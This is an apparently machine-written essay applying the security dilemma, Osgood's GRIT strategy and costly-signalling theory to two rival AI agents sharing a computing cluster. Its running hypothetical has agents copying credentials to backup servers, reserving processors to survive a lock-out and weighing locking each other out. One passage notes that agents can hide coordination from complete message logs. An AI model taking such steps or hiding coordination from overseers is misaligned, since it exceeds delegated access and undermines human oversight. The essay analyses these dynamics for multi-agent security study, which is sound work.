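# Costly signals and graduated unilateral reassurance between AI agents

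## Why peaceful intent is hard to show

Reassurance is one party's attempt to convince a rival that it does not intend to attack or exploit them. Political scientists and economists have studied it mostly between states. It is difficult because a government planning an attack has every reason to give the same assurances as one that wants peace. Theorists have proposed remedies that include costly signals, which are acts that carry information because a party with hostile aims would lose too much by performing them. Another is GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), the psychologist Charles Osgood's strategy of taking small, announced, unilateral steps and making them larger when the other side reciprocates. AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions for someone, face the same problem, but it is less clear whether the same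 remedies apply to them.

### Two agents on one cluster

Suppose two rival firms, A and B, rent the same computing cluster, and each leaves an AI agent in charge of its jobs. Each agent has enough administrative access to lock the other out, for instance by revoking its credentials, but neither has done so. A's agent then copies its credentials to a backup server and reserves a block of processors so that it could keep working if it were locked out. B's agent finds the reservation in the scheduler's log. A's agent would also want these preparations in place before locking B's agent out, so B's agent takes precautions of its own. A's agent finds those in the log, and each agent now has a reasonable case for locking the other out first.

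This is the security dilemma, which John Herz and Herbert Butterfield described around 1950. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) defines it as a situation in which policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. It can arise without any confusion, and Stephen Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates out the case in which a state knows that its protective measures threaten others and takes them anyway. A's agent may understand how the reservation looks and still judge that going without a backup would be worse.

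B's agent could respond firmly by suspending some of A's permissions, or it could give ground by releasing processors of its own. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, restates a contrast between spirals and deterrence failures from his 1976 book on perception in international politics. In a spiral, the counterpart is frightened. Firmness confirms its fears, it arms further, and the two parties end up in a fight even though their differences could be bridged. In a deterrence failure, the counterpart is aggressive, and a concession persuades it that the other side lacks resolve. According to *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the 1976 book, the aggressor concludes that its threats worked, demands more, and then disregards a later warning that is serious. Sometimes firmness and concession both work, and sometimes neither does. The difficult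 cases are those in which one helps and the other makes matters worse.

On Jervis's reading, people who argue for firmness and people who argue for conciliation mostly disagree about what the other side wants, and need not hold rival theories of conflict. A record of rising hostility won't settle that disagreement. The United States and Japan exchanged escalating threats through the 1930s, and Jervis thinks the escalation largely revealed an existing conflict of aims. Two frightened agents could have produced the log on the cluster, but so could one aggressive agent and its intended victim.

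Jervis adds that peaceful statesmen are bad at seeing that others may doubt their intent, because they assume their motives are obvious. When American troops moved towards the Yalu River in the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them, but China intervened. This bias of human leaders may or may not carry over to AI agents.

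### The two types

Game theorists call a party's hidden preferences its type. For an AI agent, "preferences" can mean just the ranking of outcomes that its choices follow, whatever training or instructions produced it. A security-seeking agent prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a counterpart that trusts it, while an expansionist agent prefers to exploit. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) set out the standard model in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, where they call the two types normal and bad. The tables below apply this model to the cluster, with illustrative numbers. Each cell gives the payoff to the agent whose moves label the rows.

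| Security-seeking agent (stag hunt) | Other holds back | Other locks out |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 1 (best) | −2 (worst) |
| Locks out | 0.5 (second) | 0 (third) |

| Expansionist agent (prisoner's dilemma) | Other holds back | Other locks out |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 1 (second) | −2 (worst) |
| Locks out | 1.5 (best) | 0 (third) |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, locking out the other agent gives a higher payoff whatever that agent does. The two games' payoff tables differ only in the payoff from locking out an agent that holds back. An agent with either set of payoffs does best to lock out the other if it expects to be locked out, so its conduct under suspicion reveals little about which set it has.

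How much suspicion can peace survive? Let *μ* be the probability that A's agent assigns to B's agent being expansionist, and suppose that a security-seeking B would hold back. Write *g* for the payoff from locking out a trusting counterpart (0.5 in the first table) and *l* for the loss when the other side strikes and one has held back (2 in the table). If A's agent is security-seeking, holding back earns it (1 − *μ*) − *μl* on average, and locking out earns it (1 − *μ*)*g*. Holding back is at least as good only if

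*μ* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

With these numbers the limit is one in five, and any suspicion above that rules out peace. If *l* rises to 4, because a lock-out would destroy months of work, the limit falls to one in nine. Below the limit, peace is possible but not guaranteed. When both agents move at once, mutual lock-out remains an equilibrium, because each agent does best to lock the other out if it expects the other to do the same.

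The condition has to hold for both agents. Suppose B's agent is certain that A's agent is security-seeking, but A's agent sees a 30% chance that B's is expansionist, and both know this. For A's agent, holding back is worth 0.1 and locking out is worth 0.35, so it locks out. B's agent can do the same calculation, so it locks out too. This can happen even when both agents are security-seeking.

Richer models can give even bleaker results. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, replace the two types with a continuous range. A tiny fraction of players will arm no matter what. Players who are nearly as inclined to arm do so for fear of that fraction, which gives the next group a reason to arm, and so on down the range. If types are spread out in certain ways, an arms race is certain, however rare the truly aggressive players are. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus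 of the Security Dilemma*, find a similar collapse of cooperation when players doubt the situation instead of each other's motives. Each side observes, with a slight error, whether striking first pays, and so whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Under their assumptions nobody ever cooperates, even when each side is sure that the game is a stag hunt and that the other is sure of it too.

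Taking turns can make peace more likely in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. If A's agent moves first and B's agent can see the move, A's agent gains nothing by attacking, because B's agent will attack in return. With the numbers above, A's agent would then hold back even if it saw a one-in-three chance that B's agent was hostile, provided that B's agent never misreads restraint as attack. If B's agent misreads restraint more than one time in six, A's agent needs more trust to hold back when it moves first than when both move at once.

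Acemoglu and Wolitzky make the simplifying assumption that bad players never hold back, so a single act of restraint, clearly seen, proves good intent. Their encouraging result for anyone who hopes to start a peace by going first depends on this assumption. A patient expansionist could hold back today to gain trust, then strike when more is at stake. This copying of reassuring moves is called mimicry, and any scheme of reassurance has to account for it.

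### Why saying so does not settle it

If B's agent asked the other agent what it wanted, the answer would be cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. States have also asked this question or considered asking it. Jervis recounts that the United States asked Stalin what he wanted shortly after the Second World War, and that British officials often discussed asking Hitler the same thing.

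Cheap talk can still be informative, as when a worker truthfully tells an employer which of two jobs suits her abilities because she would be miserable in the wrong one. Farrell and Rabin (1996) give this example in *Cheap Talk* and offer two tests of a statement about the speaker's plans. The statement is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed then has reason to carry out the plan. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

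If A's agent is security-seeking and announces that it will hold back, the announcement is self-committing, because against a counterpart that believes it and holds back, A's agent gets 1 from restraint and only 0.5 from a lock-out. But the announcement is not self-signalling. An agent that had decided, out of fear, to lock B out would also want B's agent to believe the announcement, since it would then get 0.5 instead of 0. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise conveys nothing. An expansionist's announcement is neither self-committing nor self-signalling, and the expansionist has even more reason to make it, so both types say the same thing.

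Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but doubted his conclusion. They suspected that talk would do a good deal to help two players coordinate on hunting the stag. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this in the laboratory and found that messages sent before acting did produce strong coordination. However, the task was only to coordinate in a stag hunt, with no expansionists to identify. Talk can help two security-seekers who have already recognised each other, but the agents on the cluster haven't yet done so.

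Baliga and Sjöström make the best theoretical case for talk. A simplified version of their model has three types of player. The very tough type always arms, the normal type arms only if almost sure that the other player will, and the fairly tough type wants to match whatever the other does. The fairly tough type most wants to know what the other will do, and will send a hawkish message to find out, even though the message makes the other more likely to arm. If very tough players are rare enough, this communication cuts the chance of an arms race from one to almost zero. But it works because dangerous players are scarce, and it never identifies them, since the normal and very tough types both send the dovish message. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British, but Hitler signed treaties that he had no intention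 of keeping. Acharya and Ramsay are more pessimistic. They find many cases in which talking first changes nothing when the doubt concerns the situation itself.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that once people have an incentive to lie, listeners dismiss even those who tell the truth. People have often overcome this through visible effort, as when someone's apology shows they have thought hard about the harm they did. AI makes such effort easy to simulate. A's agent could write forty careful pages on why it reserved those processors, but so could an agent preparing a lock-out.

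### Agents and their principals

An AI agent acts for a principal, the person, company or state that can retrain, redirect or replace it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines systems of such agents to include both agents that pursue their own objectives and agents that pursue objectives delegated by a principal. B's agent therefore has to judge both the software it is dealing with and the firm that could change that software overnight.

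Most of the theory and evidence on reassurance is about states and people. AI agents differ from both because a principal can copy and edit them, outsiders can partly inspect them, and they run very fast.

Punishment is less effective when agents can be copied. If the cluster's operator bans B's agent for bad behaviour, firm B may start an identical one elsewhere under a new name. Promises are also less reliable, because even if A's agent is security-seeking today, firm A may retrain it tomorrow. Agents act so quickly that a spiral could play out before a human operator next looks at the screen, but that speed could also let two agents exchange hundreds of small conciliatory steps in an afternoon, which no pair of governments could do.

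A firm can open its agent's code and records to a rival in a way that no statesman can open his mind, but even this may not prove peaceful intent. A historian had argued that Disraeli's cabinet would have lost its fear of Russia if it could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis replied that the Russians could use such access to deceive, so the telegrams would prove nothing. Firm A could similarly show B a well-behaved copy of its agent and run a different one. Even complete records of what agents send each other may not be enough, according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, because agents can hide coordination in innocent-looking exchanges, and agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

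When doubt about intentions persists, Jervis advises choosing policies that won't fail disastrously if the guess behind them is wrong. For a reassuring move between AI agents, this advice raises three questions: whether the move is credible, in that an expansionist would not make it merely to win trust; whether a security-seeking agent can bear the loss involved; and whether the move leaves the agent open to exploitation if its counterpart turns out to be expansionist. A move can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. If A's agent permanently gives up its administrative access, it can no longer lock anyone out, and it may lose little else if it seldom needs the access for other purposes. But it may also have given up its only means of undoing a lock-out by B.

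## Osgood's strategy of graduated unilateral steps and its safeguards

Charles Osgood would have advised A's agent against giving up its administrative access. He wanted rivals to make concessions, but only ones well within the limits of their security. He developed the strategy in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He noticed that the initials of the second title spelled GRIT, and kept the acronym because it suggested the patience the strategy would need.

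### An arms race in reverse

Arms races escalate without any agreement between the sides. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), Osgood described a deliberate version that he called calculated escalation, in which a government takes increasingly aggressive steps, hoping that its opponent will reach the limit of tolerable risk first. GRIT keeps the unilateral steps, the pressure to respond and the gradual increase, but each step is meant to lower tension. If the opponent responds in kind, both sides can risk a little more next time.

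Osgood's explanation of arms races was psychological. People who think of their own side as good infer that the enemy must be bad, so they approve of sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border and are outraged when the enemy does the same. Anxiety makes this worse, because frightened people fall back on their strongest habits just when they need a new idea. Osgood expected a series of conciliatory acts to weaken both the fear and the belief that the enemy is bad. This theory is about human minds and may not apply to an AI agent, which may have no anxiety to relieve.

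The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a working definition that Osgood gave in a talk that October. He defined a unilateral initiative as a military, cultural, economic or diplomatic activity that is peaceful in itself and gives the other side a template for an equivalent action. For example, the United States might make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first, or withdraw from some foreign bases. Osgood said that others would misunderstand words until deeds clarified them.

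### The rules for winning a response

The 1983 article sets out ten rules, and Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six from the 1962 book. The two lists largely overlap.

A government using GRIT publicly announces each step a reasonable time before carrying it out, and describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. The advance notice makes the act less unsettling and helps the opponent interpret it. Osgood also ruled out a large, sudden opening move, because the opponent might take it for a loss of confidence and become more aggressive. Jervis warned of the same danger in his account of deterrence failure.

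The announcement includes an explicit invitation to reciprocate in some form. If the government specified exactly what it wanted back, the invitation would sound like a demand backed by an implied threat. Osgood would accept almost any response that was also meant to reduce tension. He believed that reciprocating voluntarily softens an opponent more than anything else does.

The government then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything. Osgood considered this the best evidence of sincerity. The government can act without a promise because it determined before the announcement that it could bear the risk. However, an insincere government can easily keep to a schedule too while the steps are small.

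The steps should vary in subject and place. A government that made all its concessions in nuclear submarines, for example, would steadily weaken itself there. It would also keep pressing the opponent on the same subject, which would narrow the opponent's options for responding. Each act should be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible, especially early on, when the risks are small and suspicion is high.

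The 1962 book had another rule, which Osgood dropped from the 1983 list. The opponent should be unable to predict the subject, place or timing of the next step until it is announced. The rule is quoted without a reason, but a plausible one is that an opponent that sees a concession coming can prepare to profit from it, or can hold back its own concession while it waits.

Osgood's most controversial rule is that the initiatives should continue for a considerable period even if the opponent does not reciprocate. He compared them to the steady pounding of a nail, and admitted that the rule angered most military men.

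### The safeguards against exploitation

Osgood's first safeguard is that no initiative may reduce a country's capacity to inflict "unacceptable nuclear retaliation" if an opponent attacks it with nuclear weapons. He treated the nuclear force as a secure base from which a government could take limited risks. He wanted governments to state that the force was for retaliation and to keep it no larger than deterrence required.

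Nuclear weapons are a poor answer to a small incursion, so Osgood's second rule preserves the ability to meet conventional aggression with an "appropriately graded conventional response". He wanted conventional forces to be roughly equal wherever the two sides confronted each other, though both sides could reduce their forces while keeping that balance. Initiatives would begin in the calmest regions and reach the tensest ones last.

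The third safeguard ties the size of each step to the opponent's response to earlier ones. If the opponent reciprocates in good faith and on a suitable scale, the next step can be larger; otherwise, the steps continue at about the same level of risk. Spreading the steps across different areas also helps, because a loss in one area leaves the others intact.

If the opponent seizes something halfway through the programme, the second safeguard gives the government the means to resist at the level of the attack. Under the 1962 rule on persistence, it should also continue its initiatives despite "events of a tension-increasing nature elsewhere". Together the two rules imply that it should respond firmly and proportionately where the encroachment happened and keep conciliating elsewhere. But Osgood also held that threats and conciliatory promises destroy each other's credibility, and that a government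 could not mix the two strategies. The rules are compatible only if the opponent can see that the firm response is limited to undoing the encroachment, and two frightened parties may well disagree about whether it is.

The safeguards also limit the loss from each step better than they limit the total loss. Suppose a government takes steps that each risk a loss of *s*, and its opponent benefits from every one without reciprocating. After *n* steps, the government may have lost *ns*, even though no single step was dangerous. The rules on retaliation and defence protect a minimum level of military strength, but the persistence rule sets no numerical limit, so non-military losses could keep growing.

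According to Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, the ten criteria Osgood published in 1980 emphasize protection against defection much more than his earlier ones did. She also cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a party that behaved well when little was at stake will do so when the stakes are higher. Each successful round increases the temptation to behave opportunistically, so growing steps make mimicry more attractive by giving an expansionist a reason to wait.

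Osgood replied to critics who called the strategy too risky that escalation and inaction are also risky, and that with GRIT "the risk comes in small packages". This is a good answer to someone who fears one disastrous concession, but it does not answer Wheeler, because GRIT's steps are supposed to become riskier.

In *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013), Matthew Bunn describes a further safeguard. He reads Osgood as saying that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave security intact, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the strategy fails, the government can take back its concessions without major harm. The two aims conflict, because even an expansionist government risks little by making a concession it can easily reverse.

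### Disarmament, tit-for-tat and gradualism

Under Osgood's rules for GRIT, a government never gives up its power to retaliate, and it takes larger risks only after the opponent has responded. These rules distinguish GRIT from unilateral disarmament, although the two were easy to confuse. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz defined unilateral disarmament as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment, or at least of its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. Advocates of unilateral disarmament expected the other side to follow but accepted the danger that it would not.

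In a repeated game, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* treats tit-for-tat and GRIT as separate theories of cooperation. The difference matters most once a conflict is under way. Two tit-for-tat players who are attacking each other will continue, since each copies the other, whereas a player using GRIT makes a conciliatory move and may make several more even if the other side doesn't respond. Unlike tit-for-tat, GRIT also relies on announcements and varies the size of its steps.

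The strategy most similar to GRIT is gradualism, proposed by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. It also began with limited unilateral gestures that required nothing in return. Etzioni saw these gestures as the start of a longer programme in which arms control would freeze the acquisition of weapons as a step towards abolishing them. He expected the rivals to find more common ground as ideological tension fell. Osgood also hoped for disarmament, but GRIT is a set of rules for choosing the next step, and a government could follow them without accepting Etzioni's timetable or his goal of abolishing weapons.

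### Schelling's alternative and Horowitz's objection

The economist Thomas Schelling also arrived at reciprocal unilateral action, but for different reasons. His essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), argues that enemies have a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, and that this interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He doubted that any short sequence of acts could prove good faith. His example was the moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a formal agreement. Each side presumably held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did.

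In Schelling's version, a government makes a proposal by acting on it, and continues only as long as the other side matches the action. Osgood would have continued even without a match. The better version depends on the counterpart. Against an expansionist, a government following Schelling takes only one step that isn't returned, while one following Osgood may take many. But Schelling's version can stop too soon if the counterpart is a frightened security-seeker that needs to see several steps before it changes its mind.

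They also differed over what counts as a response. Osgood welcomed reciprocation in any form, but Schelling thought that tacit bargains need clear, often all-or-nothing limits. If each side chose for itself which nuclear tests to give up, he thought they were unlikely to settle on restraints that both regarded as equivalent. A complete halt would be easier to recognise and to keep. This is a difficulty for GRIT, whose steps are partial and varied by design, because a government might respond sincerely without its opponent counting the response as reciprocation.

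Horowitz listed Osgood among the advocates of unilateral initiatives and subtitled his critique "A Strategy in Search of a Theory". He thought the approach had played some part in the Washington-Moscow hot line and the test-ban agreement, but that it rested on unproven assumptions. One was that the American and Soviet systems were converging, so the Soviet Union would be willing to follow an American lead. Horowitz thought peaceful coexistence was just as likely to intensify their struggle. A second assumption was that officials would respond rationally, although officials under stress often don't. He added that initiatives might create new fear, for example among workers whose jobs depended on military production, and might become feasible only after the two governments had negotiated some settlements.

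Part of this criticism does not apply to Osgood. Horowitz accused the unilateralists of assuming that a country could take all kinds of initiatives with impunity, but Osgood included rules on retaliation and defence because he did not assume this. Osgood's own theory also began with irrational behaviour under stress. Still, Horowitz had found a gap. Osgood could explain why a frightened opponent might calm down, but he had much less to say about why an opponent with hostile aims would reciprocate, or how anyone would recognise one that was only pretending to.

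Evangelista's history of the mid-1950s disarmament talks adds a case in which neither fear nor greed was the obstacle. He concluded from declassified documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time, even though the two sides had come close on the main terms. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock, in which at least one party prefers continued rivalry to mutual restraint. Reassurance can't help there, because the refusing party may already believe that its counterpart is peaceful.

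### A schedule for the two agents on the cluster

Suppose A's agent decides to try GRIT. It keeps its administrative access and backup credentials throughout, so that it can recover from a lock-out and respond to one. It also keeps milder options, such as slowing B's jobs, which correspond to Osgood's conventional forces. It plans one step a day for five days, starting with the least sensitive matter and ending with its power to lock B out.

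For each step, A's agent estimates an exposure, which is the most working time firm A could lose if B's agent took full advantage of the step. The exposure starts at one hour, grows by an hour after each returned step, and stays the same after an unreturned one. These numbers are illustrative. A's agent adjusts the exposure by changing, for instance, how many processors it releases or how long a concession lasts.

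| Day | Step by A's agent | Exposure if B's agent has returned every earlier step | Exposure if it has returned none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows B's agent its log of administrative commands | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | Releases some of the processors it reserved | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 | Lets B's jobs go ahead of its own in the queue | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | Gives up its permission to pause B's jobs, but can still slow them | 4 hours | 1 hour |
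| 5 | Puts a delay on any order it gives to revoke B's credentials | 5 hours | 1 hour |

A's agent announces each step in the morning and carries it out at noon. It gives examples of suitable responses, such as showing a log or releasing processors, and says that others are welcome, but it does not reveal the next day's step. Every concession lapses after a day, because otherwise B's agent could collect all five, with a combined exposure of fifteen hours, and exploit them together. Only showing the log is irreversible, since B's agent keeps whatever it has learned.

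The ceiling on total unreturned losses is six hours. Before announcing a step, A's agent adds that step's exposure to the exposure from every step B's agent has left unreturned, and goes ahead only if the total is six hours or less. A step that B's agent exploits counts as unreturned, whatever B's agent offers afterwards. Counting the full exposure is cautious, because an agent that only ignores a concession may do no damage.

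If B's agent never responds, A's agent takes five one-hour steps and stops with a count of five hours. If B's agent returns the first three steps and ignores the fourth, the count is four hours. A fifth step of the same size would bring it to eight, which is above the ceiling, so A's agent must halve that step or stop. The ceiling overrides Osgood's persistence rule, under which A's agent would continue at the same level of risk.

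If B's agent takes more processors than A's agent released on the second day, A's agent slows B's jobs by a similar amount until B's agent returns the extra ones. The lost time counts towards the ceiling, and the third step goes ahead if it still fits under that ceiling. An attempted lock-out ends the schedule at once.

An expansionist B could return four steps and exploit the fifth, and firm A would lose five hours. B would gain more by waiting than by exploiting A on the first day, so the schedule limits the damage from mimicry but does not reveal it. The greater danger comes afterwards, if A's agent takes five good days as proof that it can trust B's agent with a month's work. The ceiling also covers only the losses that the steps add, so it excludes what firm A would lose in a lock-out even if its agent had never made a concession.

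### Which rules carry over to software

Software can announce a step and carry it out on time more easily than governments can. A's agent can publish a timestamped message, and a scheduler can execute the step at noon without anyone backing out, unless firm A intervenes. Graduation is also easy to program once someone has set the exposures. An open invitation is harder, because A's agent needs a way to decide whether an unexpected act by B's agent is a response. Schelling's concern about clear limits is especially relevant to an agent that follows a fixed test.

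Unpredictability may be hard to maintain. If firm B has a copy of the model behind A's agent, it can run the copy through the same situation and see what the copy does next. A's agent could choose the order of its later steps at random, within the limits on risk, so that even a perfect copy would not reveal that order.

Varying the steps protects a government because a concession in one region needn't weaken it in another. On a cluster, concessions that seem separate may combine to weaken an agent. The log might show when A's agent makes its backups, and priority in the queue might let B's agent fill the cluster at that moment. A's agent would have to estimate the exposure from each step together with everything it had already disclosed, and a mistake in that estimate could make the six-hour ceiling meaningless.

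Persistence needs the most rethinking. Osgood imagined a long series of announced acts, during which leaders would reconsider and public opinion would build. Two AI agents could complete a thousand rounds before anyone at either firm had read the first message. If B's agent follows a fixed policy, a thousand refusals may be one decision repeated, and further steps will not change it. There is also no reason to assume that reciprocating would soften B's agent as Osgood thought it softened people, though it might soften the people at firm B who approved the act.

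A better measure of persistence between AI agents is the number of real opportunities the other side has had to change its policy. Such an opportunity arises when B's agent receives new evidence that its policy takes into account, or when someone at firm B reviews its instructions. The five-day schedule allows for both. The two agents could move faster once B's agent has begun to respond, but a burst of unreturned concessions in a single second would reach the ceiling before firm B could answer.

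## What a reassuring move must cost, in signalling theory

An expansionist could keep to the five-day schedule as easily as a security-seeker. Economists developed signalling theory to explain how people prove things about themselves that others cannot see. The theory gives conditions under which an expansionist would not copy a reassuring move.

### When a signal separates the types

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity before hiring them. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education does not raise anyone's productivity, but a level of education *y* costs less productive workers *y* in money and effort, and costs more productive workers *y*/2.

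Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *t*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reached the threshold would net 2 − *t*, which is less than 1 if *t* is above 1. A more productive worker would net 2 − *t*/2, which is more than 1 if *t* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer can infer productivity from it exactly. An outcome like this, in which each type reveals itself by acting differently, is called separation.

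Education works as a signal here only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would all respond to the wage offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing. Even when signalling works, it can leave every worker worse off. Suppose half the workers are in each group. Without signalling, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 minus an education that costs them more than 0.5, which leaves them with less than 1.5. Similarly, a security-seeker can end up worse off by sending a costly signal to a counterpart that would have trusted it anyway.

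To apply this to reassurance, write *V*ₛ for what a counterpart's trust is worth to a security-seeker, compared with its mistrust, and *V*ₑ for what that trust is worth to an expansionist. Write *C*ₛ and *C*ₑ for what the signal costs each of them. The types separate if

*C*ₛ ≤ *V*ₛ and *C*ₑ ≥ *V*ₑ.

If *C*ₑ is less than *V*ₑ, the expansionist mimics. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

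*C*ₑ − *C*ₛ ≥ *V*ₑ − *V*ₛ.

Spence's workers all gain the same amount by convincing the employer, so the right-hand side is zero for them. An expansionist usually gains more from being trusted than a security-seeker does, because it can exploit the trust. On the cluster, the expansionist gained 1.5 and the security-seeker gained 1. A reassuring move must therefore cost the expansionist more than it costs the security-seeker, by at least the difference between their gains.

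For example, suppose that B's trust is worth 10 to A's agent if it is security-seeking, and 16 if it is an expansionist that will use the trust to lock B out. Without trust, both types get 0. A's agent tries to prove its good faith by deleting some of firm A's prepaid computing credits, which is a flat cost because either type loses the same amount. An expansionist would be willing to delete up to 16, but a security-seeker would stop at 10, so any deletion large enough to deter the expansionist also deters the security-seeker. If B's agent demanded a deletion of 12, only an expansionist could profit by complying, so B's agent should treat compliance as a warning.

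### Four kinds of cost

Flat costs work better in theories of threats. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways leaders can show they mean what they say. They can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although the ability to do so raises the risk of war.

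A sunk cost can make a threat credible because a government that would really fight over a territory tends to value it more than one that is bluffing, and so will accept a higher cost to keep a challenger away. With reassurance, the dishonest party will accept the higher cost, so results about threats can't simply be reversed to cover promises of restraint.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the signaller incurs them and in whether they depend on what the signaller does later. Separating these two differences gives four kinds of cost.

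| | The signaller loses it whatever it does later | The loss depends on what the signaller does later |
|---|---|---|
| Payment now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Payment later | Installment cost | Tied-hands cost |

Quek's example of an installment cost is the yearly expense of running a US nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost. An observer may discount the installments because they lie in the future or because the signaller might stop paying.

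A reducible cost is one that the signaller incurs now and can partly recover through its later conduct. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money at once, but the shelters would reduce its losses in a war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which Quek classes as a signal of this kind. The block of processors that A's agent reserved on the cluster was arguably another, since it had an upfront cost and would make a lock-out less harmful to A. A reducible cost can reassure only if the signaller recovers it by holding back.

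Quek also tested the four kinds in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that country X had threatened war over territory and had sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
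| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that only reducible costs raise credibility when they are small. But ratings in the zero-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the threats alone seems to have affected people's judgments considerably. The reducible signal also started from the lowest rating, which accounts for part of its steep rise. At the highest cost it did about as well as tying hands, and both did better than the two costs that X would bear regardless. This roughly fits the theory, but the participants were people judging threats, and AI agents may judge promises of restraint differently.

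### A bond that an expansionist would not post

A's agent can make its cost depend on its conduct by posting a bond, an asset that it gets back if it behaves and forfeits if someone catches it breaking its word. Suppose the cluster's operator holds 20 of firm A's computing credits. Going without the credits while the operator holds them costs firm A 1, whichever type its agent is. If A's agent locks B out, the operator has an 80% chance of establishing what happened and keeping the bond.

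A security-seeker that posts the bond and doesn't exploit B's trust gets 10 − 1 = 9. An expansionist that posts it and then exploits that trust can expect 16 − 1 − (0.8 × 20) = −1. It would do better to refuse the bond and get 0, so the two types separate.

The result depends heavily on the operator's accuracy. If the chance of forfeiture is only 50%, exploitation yields 16 − 1 − 10 = 5, and mimicry is worthwhile again. The break-even point is 75%. A larger bond can make up for weak detection. At a 50% chance, a bond of 30 would reduce the expansionist's expected gain to zero. But a larger bond also means honest agents lose more when the operator makes mistakes. If the operator wrongly confiscates one honest agent's bond in ten, a security-seeker with a bond of 30 loses 3 on average, and its gain from trust falls from 9 to 6. If the operator confiscated bonds from honest and dishonest agents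 equally often, the bond would again be a flat cost.

So far the expansionist has valued trust only as something to exploit. But in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, an expansionist also gained from mutual restraint, though it gained more from exploitation. Suppose peace is worth 10 to it as well. With an 80% chance of forfeiture, it now does better to post the bond and behave, for a payoff of 9, than to refuse the bond. The bond restrains the expansionist, so B's agent is safe for the time being. But B's agent learns nothing about which type it is dealing with, because both types post the bond and behave.

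A bond can restrain this expansionist more easily than it can separate the types. To keep the expansionist peaceful, the expected forfeiture only has to cover the 6 that exploitation would add to the value of peace, so with a bond of 20, a 30% chance of forfeiture is enough. Separating the types is impossible at any chance of forfeiture, because an expansionist that values peace at 10 will always pay 1 to get it. Restraint may be enough for an agent that cares only about how its counterpart behaves, but it lasts only as long as the bond does. If the operator returns the credits after a quiet year, B's agent should not take that year as evidence that it no longer needs the bond.

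### Honesty without waste

This bond costs a security-seeker only 1, and it would deter exploitation almost as well if it cost nothing. That conflicts with the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. It holds that a signal is believable because it is wasteful. On this view, a peacock's train is convincing because carrying such a burden shows that the bird has strength to spare.

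*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) argues that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. The principle became the textbook explanation after Alan Grafen published a 1990 mathematical model that seemed to confirm it. In that model, a low-quality male who produced a stronger signal would lose more in survival than he would gain in reproduction. The paper points out that this prospective loss keeps the signals honest, and that Grafen misread his own model when he attributed their honesty to waste. How much survival an honest male gives up for his signal does not affect the result. In other models, signalling can be equally costly for all signallers, because they differ in how much they benefit. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one, so begging can be worthwhile only for the hungry chick.

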